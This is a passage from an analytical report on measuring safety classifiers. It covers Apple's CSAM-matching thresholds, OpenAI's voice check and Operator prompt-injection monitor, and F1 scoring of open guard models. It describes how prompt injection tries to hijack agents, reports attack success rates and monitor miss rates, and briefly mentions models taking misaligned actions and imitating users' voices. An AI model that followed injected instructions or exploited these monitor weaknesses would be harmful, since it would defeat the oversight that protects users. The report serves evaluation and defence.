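For an account with 100,000 photos and an error rate of one in a million, λ is 0.1. The chance of at least one false match is almost 10%, so a system that flagged accounts after a single match would be useless. The chance of seven or more false matches is about one in 50 billion, which still misses the target. The chance of eight or more is about one in 4 trillion, so a threshold of 8 would be enough for this account.

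Apple did not publish the library size it assumed, but Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on a security blog, points out that anyone can solve for it. At one error in a million, 30 matches meet the target for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos. The number of matches needed varies with both assumptions:

| Photos in the account | False matches per photo | Matches needed to meet the target |
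|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 in 100 million (measured) | 5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million (assumed) | 8 |
| 5.7 million | 3 in 100 million (measured) | 9 |
| 5.7 million | 1 in a million (assumed) | 30 |

With a threshold of 30, an ordinary user's account would stay within the target even if the test had greatly underestimated NeuralHash's error rate. An account with 100,000 photos, for example, would stay within it even if NeuralHash wrongly matched one photo in 17,000, almost 60 times the assumed worst-case rate.

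Some of that room was necessary. Three errors in 100 million rule out a rate of one in a million for photos like those in the main test. But finding no errors in 500,000 adult images is compatible with a true rate of up to six in a million, well above Apple's worst case. At that rate, someone with 100,000 such images would have about a one-in-4-million chance of reaching eight false matches and a negligible chance of reaching 30.

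The sample was also small compared with the traffic. In *Revisiting First Impressions*, the privacy research group Open Privacy notes that WhatsApp users were already sending 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017 and guesses that iCloud handled a similar order of magnitude. At that volume, the measured error rate would produce 135 false matches a day, and the assumed rate would produce 4,500. Requiring many matches in the same account would keep almost all of those photos away from reviewers.

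Apple kept the option of lowering the threshold once it had measured NeuralHash's errors in use, but promised never to go below what the one-in-a-trillion target required. It also promised to publish the threshold for each version of its operating systems. Apple could only calculate whether a threshold met the target, because testing that directly would have taken trillions of accounts.

### Why independence is the weak assumption

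The calculation multiplies small probabilities, which is valid only if one false match in an account doesn't make another more likely. But people often take several photos of the same scene, and NeuralHash was designed to give visually similar images the same hash. If one of those photos falsely matched, the others might too.

*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the cryptographic protocol, which counts photos by their identifiers and allows photos with different identifiers to have the same hash. Suppose an account contains 40 near-identical frames that share one hash. At Apple's assumed error rate, that hash has a one-in-a-million chance of being a false match, in which case all 40 would count as matches and the account would pass the threshold at once. This chance is a million times the target, and at the measured rate it would still be 30,000 times the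 target. Apple could have removed near-duplicates before counting, but its published calculation doesn't include that step.

False matches can also cluster in particular accounts because people photograph different things. Open Privacy objected that Apple had said almost nothing about its test photos and that NeuralHash might not perform equally well on all kinds of image. If one account in a million consisted of 100,000 photos of a kind that NeuralHash wrongly matches once in a thousand, each of these accounts would have about 100 false matches. Apple's servers would flag practically all of these accounts, so the average risk across all accounts would be about one in a million. A random sample of 100 million photos would include only about 100 from such accounts, and those would probably produce no false matches, so the test could look as good as Apple's did.

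Open Privacy also pointed out that the error rate depends on the size of the database, which Apple had not disclosed. Doubling the number of hashes would roughly double a photo's chance of a false match. The margin up to 30 easily covers that, because it protects against an error rate that is too high for everyone, but it protects much less against errors that occur together.

The assumption fails completely under deliberate attack. Researchers found pairs of unrelated images with the same NeuralHash, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of content moderation in encrypted systems. An attacker who can make one harmless image that matches the database can just as easily make 30 and send them to a victim. Educated Guesswork considered Apple's derivation reasonable for accidental matches but said it did not work at all against an attacker.

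Apple answered that the second hash would reject engineered matches, and that reviewers would see that any pictures that got through were harmless. Educated Guesswork added that the second hash would have to stay secret, but that Apple could protect and replace it more easily because it ran only on servers. These are reasonable defences against an innocent person being reported to NCMEC, but the system's safety then depends on how well the second hash and the reviewers perform, and Apple published no error rate for either.

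### Missed images had no target

Apple set no comparable limit on how much abuse material the system could miss. It showed its experimental results to Forsyth, a computer-vision researcher, and published his review, *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021). The review described the false-negative rate only as "moderate", but Forsyth thought the system was nearly certain to catch anyone who tried to store many known images.

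That may well be true of large collections, but the high threshold made smaller ones much less likely to be flagged. Someone with 20 known images would never reach 30 matches, however good NeuralHash was. If it recognised each known image with an independent 80% chance, an account with 50 would have more than a 99.9% chance of being flagged, while an account with 35 would probably escape. Recall for accounts would therefore depend on how many known images offenders typically store, which Apple could not know without examining their accounts.

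Other parts of the design lowered recall too. Apple would use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had submitted, so that no single government could add images of its choosing. This would exclude abuse images known in only one jurisdiction. Bhowmick and colleagues also allowed the protocol to skip a small random share of the database to improve performance. Educated Guesswork noted in an earlier post that the system recognised only images already on the list, so it could not detect new abuse images. Anyone who turned off iCloud Photos would avoid the matching.

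Each of these choices can be defended, but without a recall target, Apple never had to check whether together they caused too many misses. It also couldn't use its review capacity to set a limit on the number of flags. Daring Fireball's *Apple Publishes FAQ for Their New Child Safety Features* (2021) observed that nobody knew how common abuse material was on iCloud Photos, and wondered whether Apple was ready to review a possibly "staggering" number of correctly flagged accounts. The previous year, Facebook had reported 20 million instances to NCMEC and Google had reported 546,000.

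### Matching other kinds of image

The most damaging objection was that a government might force Apple to add political material, since NeuralHash would match whatever images the database contained. The system could then report people for dissent even with a false-positive rate of zero, meaning that every match was a true match to the list.

Apple replied that it would refuse such demands. It said every device would carry the same set of hashes, so nobody could target an individual by changing the list, in an FAQ reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Publishes FAQ to Address Concerns About CSAM Detection and Messages Scanning* (2021). Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, promised "multiple levels of auditability", according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021). Outside auditors could confirm that the database contained only hashes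 supplied by organisations in two jurisdictions, and reviewers would reject anything other than child abuse material.

The critics doubted that Apple could keep these promises. 9to5Mac (2021) pointed out that a company can refuse a government only where the law allows it, and that Apple had already removed apps in China to comply with the law. Educated Guesswork argued that two governments could agree to submit each other's images, which would satisfy the two-jurisdiction rule. An audit would then confirm that Apple had combined the lists correctly, but not what the images showed. The promise about reviewers was probably the strongest safeguard, but it was company policy and did not limit what the technology could do.

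In *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk (2026) used the plan as a case study. They found that critics had largely accepted Apple's security proofs but objected to what the proofs left out, such as how far users would have to trust Apple's staff. They also identified a risk they believe nobody had discussed publicly. The protocol hid the matches of accounts below the threshold, but the way iCloud encrypted stored photos could still reveal who held a known image. The threshold of 30 might therefore have failed to protect the privacy of accounts below it.

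Apple dropped the plan in 2022. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Further Clarity on Why It Abandoned Plan to Detect CSAM* (2023) reports that Apple gave its fullest explanation the following year, in a reply to Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted the company to detect and report abuse material in iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's private photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to surveillance of other kinds of content. A later version of Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* describes warnings about nudity in messages and other apps, but no matching of stored photos.

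In theory, the design comfortably met its target. Apple still abandoned it over concerns that the target did not measure. Raising the threshold to 60 or even 600 matches would not have resolved these concerns.

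## GPT-4o's voice check and Operator's prompt-injection monitor: what a small test set can show

Apple tested its matching software on 100 million harmless photos, but measuring recall requires harmful examples, and the developer of a new kind of product may have only a few dozen. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI reported near-perfect recall for two early classifiers. One checked the voice of its GPT-4o model, and the other looked for hidden instructions aimed at Operator, an agent that used a web browser. The reliability of such results depends largely on the number of test examples.

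### A perfect score on an unknown number of clips

GPT-4o can hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A model that can copy voices could also help criminals impersonate people. OpenAI therefore limited GPT-4o to preset voices created with actors and added a classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks. If the voice doesn't match the chosen preset, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

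OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's voice classifier had a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, with a recall of 1.0 in both. The tests included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and samples of human speech. OpenAI said the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice and called the remaining risk minimal, but did not publish how many clips it tested.

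A classifier with a true recall of 86% has about a 5% chance of catching 20 out of 20 clips, so a perfect score on 20 clips is weak evidence that recall is higher than 86%. A perfect score on 100 clips would support a recall above 97%, and one on 1,000 clips would support a recall above 99.7%.

The precision figures are also hard to interpret because they depend on what share of the clips were deviations. If half were, a precision of 0.96 implies a false-positive rate of 4.2%, but if one in ten were, it implies only 0.46%. OpenAI acknowledged that the system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary. Precision was only one percentage point lower for those languages, and outsiders can't tell whether that gap is more than chance without knowing the number of clips.

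### One miss in 77 attempts

Operator carried out tasks such as ordering groceries or sending email. An agent like this is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions on a web page or in an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes 31 test scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62% of them without safeguards and in 23% after safety training.

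OpenAI added a monitor to catch prompt injections that the model missed. The monitor checked the screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible injection, and the user could then decide whether to continue. OpenAI tuned the monitor for high recall and tested it on 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions. It caught 76, or 98.7%, which OpenAI rounded to 99%. The one it missed was a borderline case that had not worked on Operator.

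The exact 95% binomial interval for 76 out of 77 runs from 93.0% to 99.97%. A monitor with a true catch rate at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of catching 76 or more attempts, and one at the upper end would have the same chance of catching 76 or fewer. The result is compatible with a monitor that misses about one attack in 14 and with one that misses about one in 3,000.

Simpler methods fail when a result is this close to 100%. The usual textbook approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval from 96.2% to 101.2%. Another common method, the bootstrap, draws repeated samples from the test results. If the test had no misses, none of those samples can contain one, so the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals in its tests of dangerous capabilities can be too narrow when there are few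 attempts and the pass rate is near 0% or 100%.

The test measured the monitor's false-positive rate much more precisely. The monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or 0.34%, with a 95% interval of about 0.25% to 0.45%. But an agent looks at many screens, and if false flags were independent, a 50-screen task would have about a 15% chance of at least one needless pause. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, only about 3% of flags would be correct. This many false flags may be acceptable, since each takes a moment of the user's attention, while a missed attack could expose private email.

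OpenAI also reported a precision of 90%. With 76 correct flags, that implies only about eight false ones, so the figure cannot include the 46 false flags on ordinary screens. Counting those 46 instead would give a precision of 62%.

### How many examples a target needs

If a classifier makes no errors on n independent examples, the result supports an error rate below m at 95% confidence when

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

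For small m, this means that n must be about 3 / m. If the classifier makes a few errors, the developer needs more examples to support the same claim:

| Claim | Examples needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall above 95% | 59 harmful | 93 | 124 |
| Recall above 99% | 299 harmful | 473 | 628 |
| False-positive rate below 0.1% | About 3,000 harmless | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |
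| False-positive rate below 0.04% | About 7,500 harmless | About 11,900 | About 15,700 |

These numbers use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side that matters for the target. Operator's monitor missed one of 77 attempts, which gives a lower bound on recall of 94.0%. With one miss, the test would have needed 93 attempts to support a recall above 95%.

The smallest test that can support a claim is often a poor choice, because a good classifier will probably fail it. A classifier with a true recall of 98% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 examples. A test with 234 examples that allows up to six misses would support the same claim, and the same classifier would have about an 80% chance of passing.

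All of this assumes the examples are independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 attacks and rephrases each one ten times. If the classifier either catches every version of an attack or misses every version, the 300 examples provide no more information than 30 would, and a perfect score supports a recall above about 90% rather than 99%. Operator's 77 attempts came from red-teaming sessions, where a tester may try several variants of one idea, so the interval above is probably too narrow.

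Repeated attacks can be far from independent, as test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reported that in one setting without safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one success in 200 would be practically certain. In another setting, all 200 attempts failed, which would support a success rate below 1.5% if the attempts were independent.

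### Applying the target to the lower bound

The hypothetical service described earlier needs a recall of at least 94.5%. If its developer applied that criterion to the measured recall, a classifier that falls short of the target could pass by luck, especially on a small test. A classifier with a true recall of 90% has a 39% chance of passing a test of 20 examples by catching at least 19. It would have almost no chance of passing on 1,000 examples, so the developer would have an incentive to test less.

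Applying the recall target to the lower confidence bound removes this incentive. A classifier whose true recall is below the target then has at most a 5% chance of passing, however small the test set, and a classifier whose true recall is above the target is more likely to pass if the test set is large. For the false-positive rate, the developer should apply the limit to the upper bound.

If the service's criterion had applied to Operator's monitor, the measured recall of 98.7% would have passed by more than four percentage points, but the lower bound of 94.0% would have failed. The lower bound would also have passed if the test had included eight more attempts and the monitor had caught them all.

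The main objection to a strict bound is that harmful examples can be scarce, and some are dangerous or illegal to collect, so requiring enough of them might delay a classifier that is in fact good enough. The developer could accept 90% confidence instead, which lowers the number of examples needed to show a recall above 95% from 59 to 45. This is legitimate if the developer decides on it before the test, but doing it afterwards is another way of lowering the target.

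### Testing again after a fix

After one red-teaming session uncovered new attacks, OpenAI updated Operator's monitor and raised its recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Fast repairs are valuable because attackers keep changing their methods. But OpenAI did not say which attempts it used to measure the 79%, or whether it measured the 99% on attempts the updated monitor had never seen. If it used the same 77 attempts for both, the monitor caught 61 before the update and 76 after, so the update corrected 15 of 16 misses.

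A retest on the same examples would show that the monitor now handles those attacks, but it would be poor evidence about new ones. Even a monitor that had memorised the 16 missed screens would score 100%. If the update had raised recall on new attacks from 79% to 90%, the monitor could score 99% on the old examples but would score about 90% on a fresh set. The confidence interval does not account for this difference, because it is valid only if the developer did not use the test examples to improve the classifier.

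One solution is to divide newly discovered attacks into two groups before updating the classifier, then use one group for the update and the other to test it. The developer should divide them by technique, because otherwise rephrased versions of one attack could end up in both groups. The old examples are still useful for checking that the update hasn't undone earlier fixes. The developer also needs to measure the false-positive rate again, because a classifier can easily catch more attacks by flagging more inputs overall, including harmless ones.

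In July 2026 OpenAI tested a new monitor for long agent sessions by replaying a small set of cases where the model had taken misaligned actions. Replays are a sensible first check, but they have the same limitation as a retest on known misses.

OpenAI took more care to separate training and test attacks when it measured how well GPT-6 Astra itself resists jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker model whose attacks OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI also retested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest attackers.

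The source of the attacks can matter as much as their number. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and the model became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI used the same approach for Astra, which resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's GPT-Red tests. On 1,810 attacks curated by Gray Swan, an outside testing company, OpenAI reported an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% when attackers had 15 attempts per scenario. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because repeated attempts make success more likely, but publishing only the first would make the model look much more resistant.

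Repeated tries raise the chance of a lucky perfect score, even when each test uses new examples. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a classifier, each with a true recall of exactly 95%, and uses 59 new examples for each version. The chance that at least one version gets a perfect score is 39%. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would need to require a perfect score on 104 examples in each test.

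### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, in May 2025 but kept the same monitor. OpenAI (2025) called the monitor the "primary layer of defense" against prompt injection but published no new recall figure for it. It did retest the model, whose susceptibility had fallen from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario in a set of 31.

ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with other research tools, followed in July 2025. OpenAI said it had several automated monitors and filters for prompt injection and could update them quickly, but it published figures only for the model's own behaviour, not the recall or precision of the monitors and filters. In the hardest category, where attacks tried to make the agent fetch private data and pass it on, the model resisted 67% of attacks, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator.

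The missing figure matters most when attacks often fool the model. If ChatGPT agent's monitors caught 98.7% of the attacks that fooled the model, about 0.4% of all attacks in that category would succeed. If they caught only 94%, the lower bound on recall for Operator's monitor, about 2% would succeed.

By 2026 OpenAI was publishing much more about its models' resistance to prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates against direct attacks and higher rates when attacks came through tools or outside content. These results also describe the model's own resistance rather than the performance of a separate monitor.

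In September 2026 OpenAI published recall results for Auto-review, a monitor used with its always-on "dots" agents. Auto-review judges whether certain commands are safe to run, whatever prompted them, so it is only a rough counterpart to Operator's monitor. OpenAI built the test cases by editing real sessions from employees' agents so that an action became unauthorised. There were 30 cases in each of six categories, such as data disclosure and spending money. OpenAI described the cases as deliberately difficult and often borderline, and found somewhat lower recall when it was unclear what the user had authorised.

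Thirty cases are too few to support a strict target for any one category. A perfect score would support a recall above about 90%, and one miss would lower that bound to 85%. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited employee requests to see how often Auto-review denied them. Even zero denials would support only a false-positive rate below 0.06%, not the 0.04% that the hypothetical service needs.

OpenAI ran much larger tests of whether malicious emails could hijack the agents themselves. In 100 simulated runs, each with 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks, none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. If every email were an independent test, this would support a success rate below 0.02% per email. But emails in the same run reach the same agent in the same context. If only whole runs count as independent, the result supports a success rate below 3% per run. The 3% figure is more relevant to a user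 who wants to know whether an agent can get through several hundred emails without a successful attack.

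## Open guard models and F1 as a target

Open guard models are safety classifiers that anyone can download and run, so outsiders can retest them, unlike a monitor that runs only inside a company's product. Their makers usually compare them by F1 on public benchmarks, and a developer who adopts one may be tempted to use F1 as the launch criterion too.

### How three current guards work

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a 12-billion-parameter language model that Meta cut down from Llama 4 Scout and trained to classify text and images. Given a user's prompt or a model's answer, it outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and for unsafe content it also lists which of 14 categories of harm apply, such as violent crimes, privacy or elections. Meta released it in 2025, and *PGuard* (2026) uses it as a baseline.

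Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes and covers 119 languages and dialects. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), one version classifies finished text and another classifies each word fragment as a model generates it. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", both versions have a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on a service's rules. To create this label, the team trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half of its data, used them to label the other half, and marked their disagreements as controversial. A service can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

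OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about whether content breaks a policy written by the adopter, rather than using a fixed list of harms. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced harms, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where explained labels matter more than speed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

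### What the makers report

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on its own data and published recall and the false-positive rate alongside F1:

| Content | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Change in F1 from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +8 points |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | 0 |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +8 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +17 points |

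In the seven other languages, F1 did not change from the previous version, but recall fell by two points and the false-positive rate fell by one. A developer who looked only at F1 would have missed both changes. The English false-positive rate would be far too high for the hypothetical service described earlier, producing 1.1 million false flags a day.

Meta left out rival guards because their makers usually train them for different safety policies, so they can't be compared directly. The Qwen Team did compare its guard with rivals, and its results show why Meta was cautious. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot queries with fairly permissive labels, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

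Qwen3Guard's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better of its strict and loose modes for each of seven benchmarks, as the Qwen Team states. With a single mode, its average would be 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), both below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. Choosing the better mode is a reasonable way to show what the guard can do for an adopter whose policy matches the benchmark, but it favours Qwen3Guard in the comparison because the rivals had only one mode.

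One of the seven benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, has only 100 test cases, all harmful, according to *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025). Without harmless cases there can be no false positives, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1. F1 also makes differences in recall look smaller on such a set. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model had an F1 of 98.99 in English and 75.78 in Bengali, which correspond to recalls of 98% and 61%.

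OpenAI reported that the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 79.9 on ToxicChat and 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation benchmark. The same model scored 97.26 on the English part of *UbuntuGuard*. An adopter who required an F1 of 90 could therefore pass or fail the model depending on which benchmark they chose. An internal test supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The model's accuracy on that test was 43.6%.

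### What an F1 target rewards

A classifier with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.72 has the same F1, 0.82, as one with these values reversed. On a test set with 1,000 harmful items, they make very different mistakes:

| | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision 0.95, recall 0.72 | 280 | 38 | 0.82 |
| Precision 0.72, recall 0.95 | 50 | 369 | 0.82 |

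A service that wants to prevent its model from helping with cyberattacks would probably prefer the classifier with higher recall, while one that automatically closes flagged accounts might prefer the classifier with higher precision. The two classifiers have the same F1 because the higher-recall one's 230 extra catches exactly offset its 331 extra false flags, or about 1.4 extra false flags per extra catch.

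This exchange rate follows from the formula. In terms of the four cells,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

If F1 stays at a value f, each extra catch offsets 2/f − 1 extra false flags, which is 1.4 when F1 is 0.82 and 3 when F1 is 0.5. The rate therefore depends on how good the classifier already is, not on how severe the harm is. The developer of the hypothetical service was willing to accept 1,000 false flags to avoid one miss.

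The same formula determines the threshold that gives the highest F1. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, this threshold is half that F1. With a highest F1 of 0.82, the developer would flag requests that are at least 41% likely to be harmful, whereas the cost calculation for the service put the threshold at about 0.1%.

An F1 target also guarantees little about recall. A classifier with no false positives can reach an F1 of f with a recall of only f / (2 − f), which is 69% for an F1 of 0.82. An F1 target would have to be about 0.97 to guarantee the service's required recall of 94.5% on its own.

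If the developer already requires a precision of at least 0.80 and a recall of at least 0.85, F1 cannot be lower than 0.82, so adding a minimum F1 of 0.82 changes nothing. A higher F1 target, such as 0.90, would be a stricter requirement, but gains in either precision or recall would count toward it. Raising the minimum for the measure that matters would be clearer.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) shows that a useless classifier can get a respectable F1. The paper tests 21 general-purpose language models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which the model decides whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Since 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. o3-mini was the best at recognising safe records, getting 97% of them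 right, but its F1 was only 0.012 higher than that of always answering "unsafe", because its recall was lower.

If a share π of the items is harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), so reports need to show this baseline beside any F1 score. Wang and colleagues also calculated balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe records and the share of safe records that a model classifies correctly. Flagging everything scores only 0.5 on this measure.

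Guards with almost equal F1 scores can also differ greatly in how often they flag harmless content. In *Exstill* (2026), a company promoting its own guards compares them with four public ones on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks in six languages. One of the company's guards scored within a point of a Qwen3Guard model on F1 but flagged 9.8% of harmless items, less than half the Qwen3Guard model's rate. Llama Guard 4 flagged the fewest, 6.8%, but its English F1 was 13 to 15 points lower.

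Prevalence makes an F1 target even harder to interpret. The two-stage monitor designed earlier for the hypothetical service meets its targets for recall and false positives, but its F1 in production is only 0.32 because harmful requests are rare. On a test set that is 12% harmful, a classifier with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% has an F1 of 0.81, though it would miss 300 harmful requests a day in production. A developer that required an F1 of at least 0.80 would reject the two-stage monitor if it measured F1 on real traffic, and would accept the worse classifier if it used the test set.

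### Giving recall more weight

F-beta is a version of F1 with adjustable weights. If P is precision and R is recall,

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1. A larger β gives recall more weight. When the formula is written in counts, each miss weighs β² times as much as a false flag, so F2 gives a miss four times the weight. F2 is 0.89 for the higher-recall classifier above and 0.76 for the other.

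The developer still has to justify β. To match the exchange rate of 1,000 false flags per miss at a score of 0.82, β would need to be about 29, and the score would then be almost identical to recall unless precision was very low. F-beta also depends on prevalence, and a high β makes flagging everything look better. On R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" would get an F2 of 0.85. A developer who knows how many false flags are as bad as one miss can use that number directly to set the threshold, and has little need for F-beta.

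### Comparing guards across all thresholds

Researchers can compare guards without choosing a threshold by using the area under the precision-recall curve. They calculate precision and recall at every threshold, plot the pairs, and measure the area under the resulting curve. A perfect classifier scores 100%, while one that assigns random scores gets roughly the percentage of test examples that are harmful.

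Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, used this measure to test 20 models on 21,640 samples in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Annotators edited machine translations of existing benchmarks for one part of the test, and native speakers wrote prompts about local topics for another. A third part asked for content about things people should not do in a particular country, such as breaking a local taboo. The results for prompts included:

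| Guard | General, English | General, Southeast Asian languages | Local taboos, English | Local taboos, Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 55.0 | 45.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 86.0 | 83.2 | 52.2 | 55.7 |

Across all models, scores on general prompts were 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, with Tamil and Burmese the lowest. Scores fell much more on local taboos, but the test's labels may explain part of that drop. Tasawong and colleagues counted a third label, "sensitive", as safe for prompts and harmful for answers. The taboo set has more sensitive items than the general set, so a smaller share of its prompts counts as harmful, and that alone lowers the area under the curve. The drop on taboos was about 36 points for prompts and 21 for answers.

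The study also found that F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B was highest at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Developers often use a default of 0.5, and an adopter who kept it would get a lower F1 than these guards can reach.

The area under the curve is no better than F1 as a launch criterion, because it averages over thresholds that the developer would never use. The hypothetical service can only use thresholds with a false-positive rate of 0.04% or less, and a guard with a large area under the curve may still have poor recall at those thresholds.

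### Where F1 is useful

F1 is still a sensible way to compare models on the same test set when nobody has agreed how to weigh misses against false positives. The maker of an open guard doesn't know who will use it or how much harm a miss will do them. F1 is a single number that falls to zero if the guard catches nothing, whereas accuracy can be high merely because most items are harmless. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, calls F1 a "reliable indicator" of correct judgments, but also reports false-positive and false-negative rates.

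Such comparisons need the same formula and test software. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports three scores with F1 in their names, one of which averages F1 for the harmful class with F1 for the safe class. It also reports results for the same guard from two testing programs on 945 answers, 6.5% of them harmful. One program recorded 15 more false positives and one more miss than the other, which lowered precision from 0.689 to 0.568. These counts imply that F1 fell from about 0.76 to 0.67, while the false-positive rate rose only from 2.6% to 4.3%.

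A guard's score can also change from one run to the next. *DynaGuard* (2025) repeated its tests with different random seeds and found that ShieldGemma's F1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 11 points on six public benchmarks, compared with less than 2 for Llama Guard 3. It also failed to reproduce a guard's published F1 of 77.5, measuring 64.5 instead, and found that some of that guard's outputs lacked a verdict on the answer. A lead of one or two points on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one guard is better than another.

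### What an adopter should measure

An adopter can use published F1 scores to choose a few candidate guards, but should use its own traffic to set each one's threshold. As in the Neyman-Pearson method, it chooses the highest false-positive rate it will accept and finds the threshold that gives this rate on its harmless traffic. It then measures each guard's recall on examples that its own policy counts as harmful. The adopter can compare the guards on recall because they all wrongly flag the same share of harmless traffic.

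Reaching a chosen false-positive rate requires a score, but guards such as Llama Guard 4 output a word. Tasawong and colleagues obtained scores from the probabilities that the guard assigned to "safe" and "unsafe", and an adopter that runs a downloaded guard can do the same. Many commercial services return only a few grades, such as low, medium and high, so an adopter may be unable to reach the false-positive rate it wants.

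Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used this method to compare four open guards, setting each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from the WildChat collection and measuring recall on 647 harmful requests. Every guard caught a larger share of the requests that the protected model refused than of those it answered. A missed request does no harm if the model refuses it anyway, so an adopter should also measure recall on only the harmful requests that its own model would answer.

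*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found no false alarms for several classifiers on 125 harmless examples. That result is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 2.9%, so the hypothetical service would need far more harmless examples to check its limit of 0.04%.

*Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation, uses one threshold for 16 public datasets and limits false positives to 1% of the harmless items in all of them combined. This is better than maximising F1 without a limit, but the false-positive rate on any one dataset can still be well above 1%. An adopter with distinct groups of users, such as programmers and schoolchildren, should check the rate for each group separately.

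Recall needs a separate minimum for each category of harm. Meta's 69% recall for English is an equally weighted average of 13 categories, so a guard could reach it while catching nothing in one category and about 75% in each of the others. On 27 categories based on the EU AI Act, *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that the F1 of an older guard, Llama Guard 2, ranged from 0.053 to 0.821, with an average of 0.478. For categories that depend on current facts, such as defamation and elections, Meta advises using more complex systems if a service is highly sensitive to those harms.

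False positives add up across categories. If a guard had 13 categories that each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, with no overlap, it would flag 13% of harmless requests in total. The adopter therefore has to divide one overall false-positive limit among the categories, and can give most of it to those where a miss would do the most damage.

Each language needs its own minimum too, so thirteen categories in eight languages would require 104 tests. If the adopter required a recall above 95% in each and used the smallest possible test, with 59 harmful examples and no misses allowed, it would need 6,136 examples. Even a guard with a true recall of 98% everywhere would probably fail about 70 of the tests. A more realistic plan would set strict minimums, with larger tests, for a few severe harms in the languages that most users write in. The adopter could combine milder categories, since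 an average over scarce examples is mostly noise. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* found that rare categories accounted for most of the uncertainty in its average F1, and that several apparent differences between the best models were within that uncertainty.

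## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: from an unusable prototype to production

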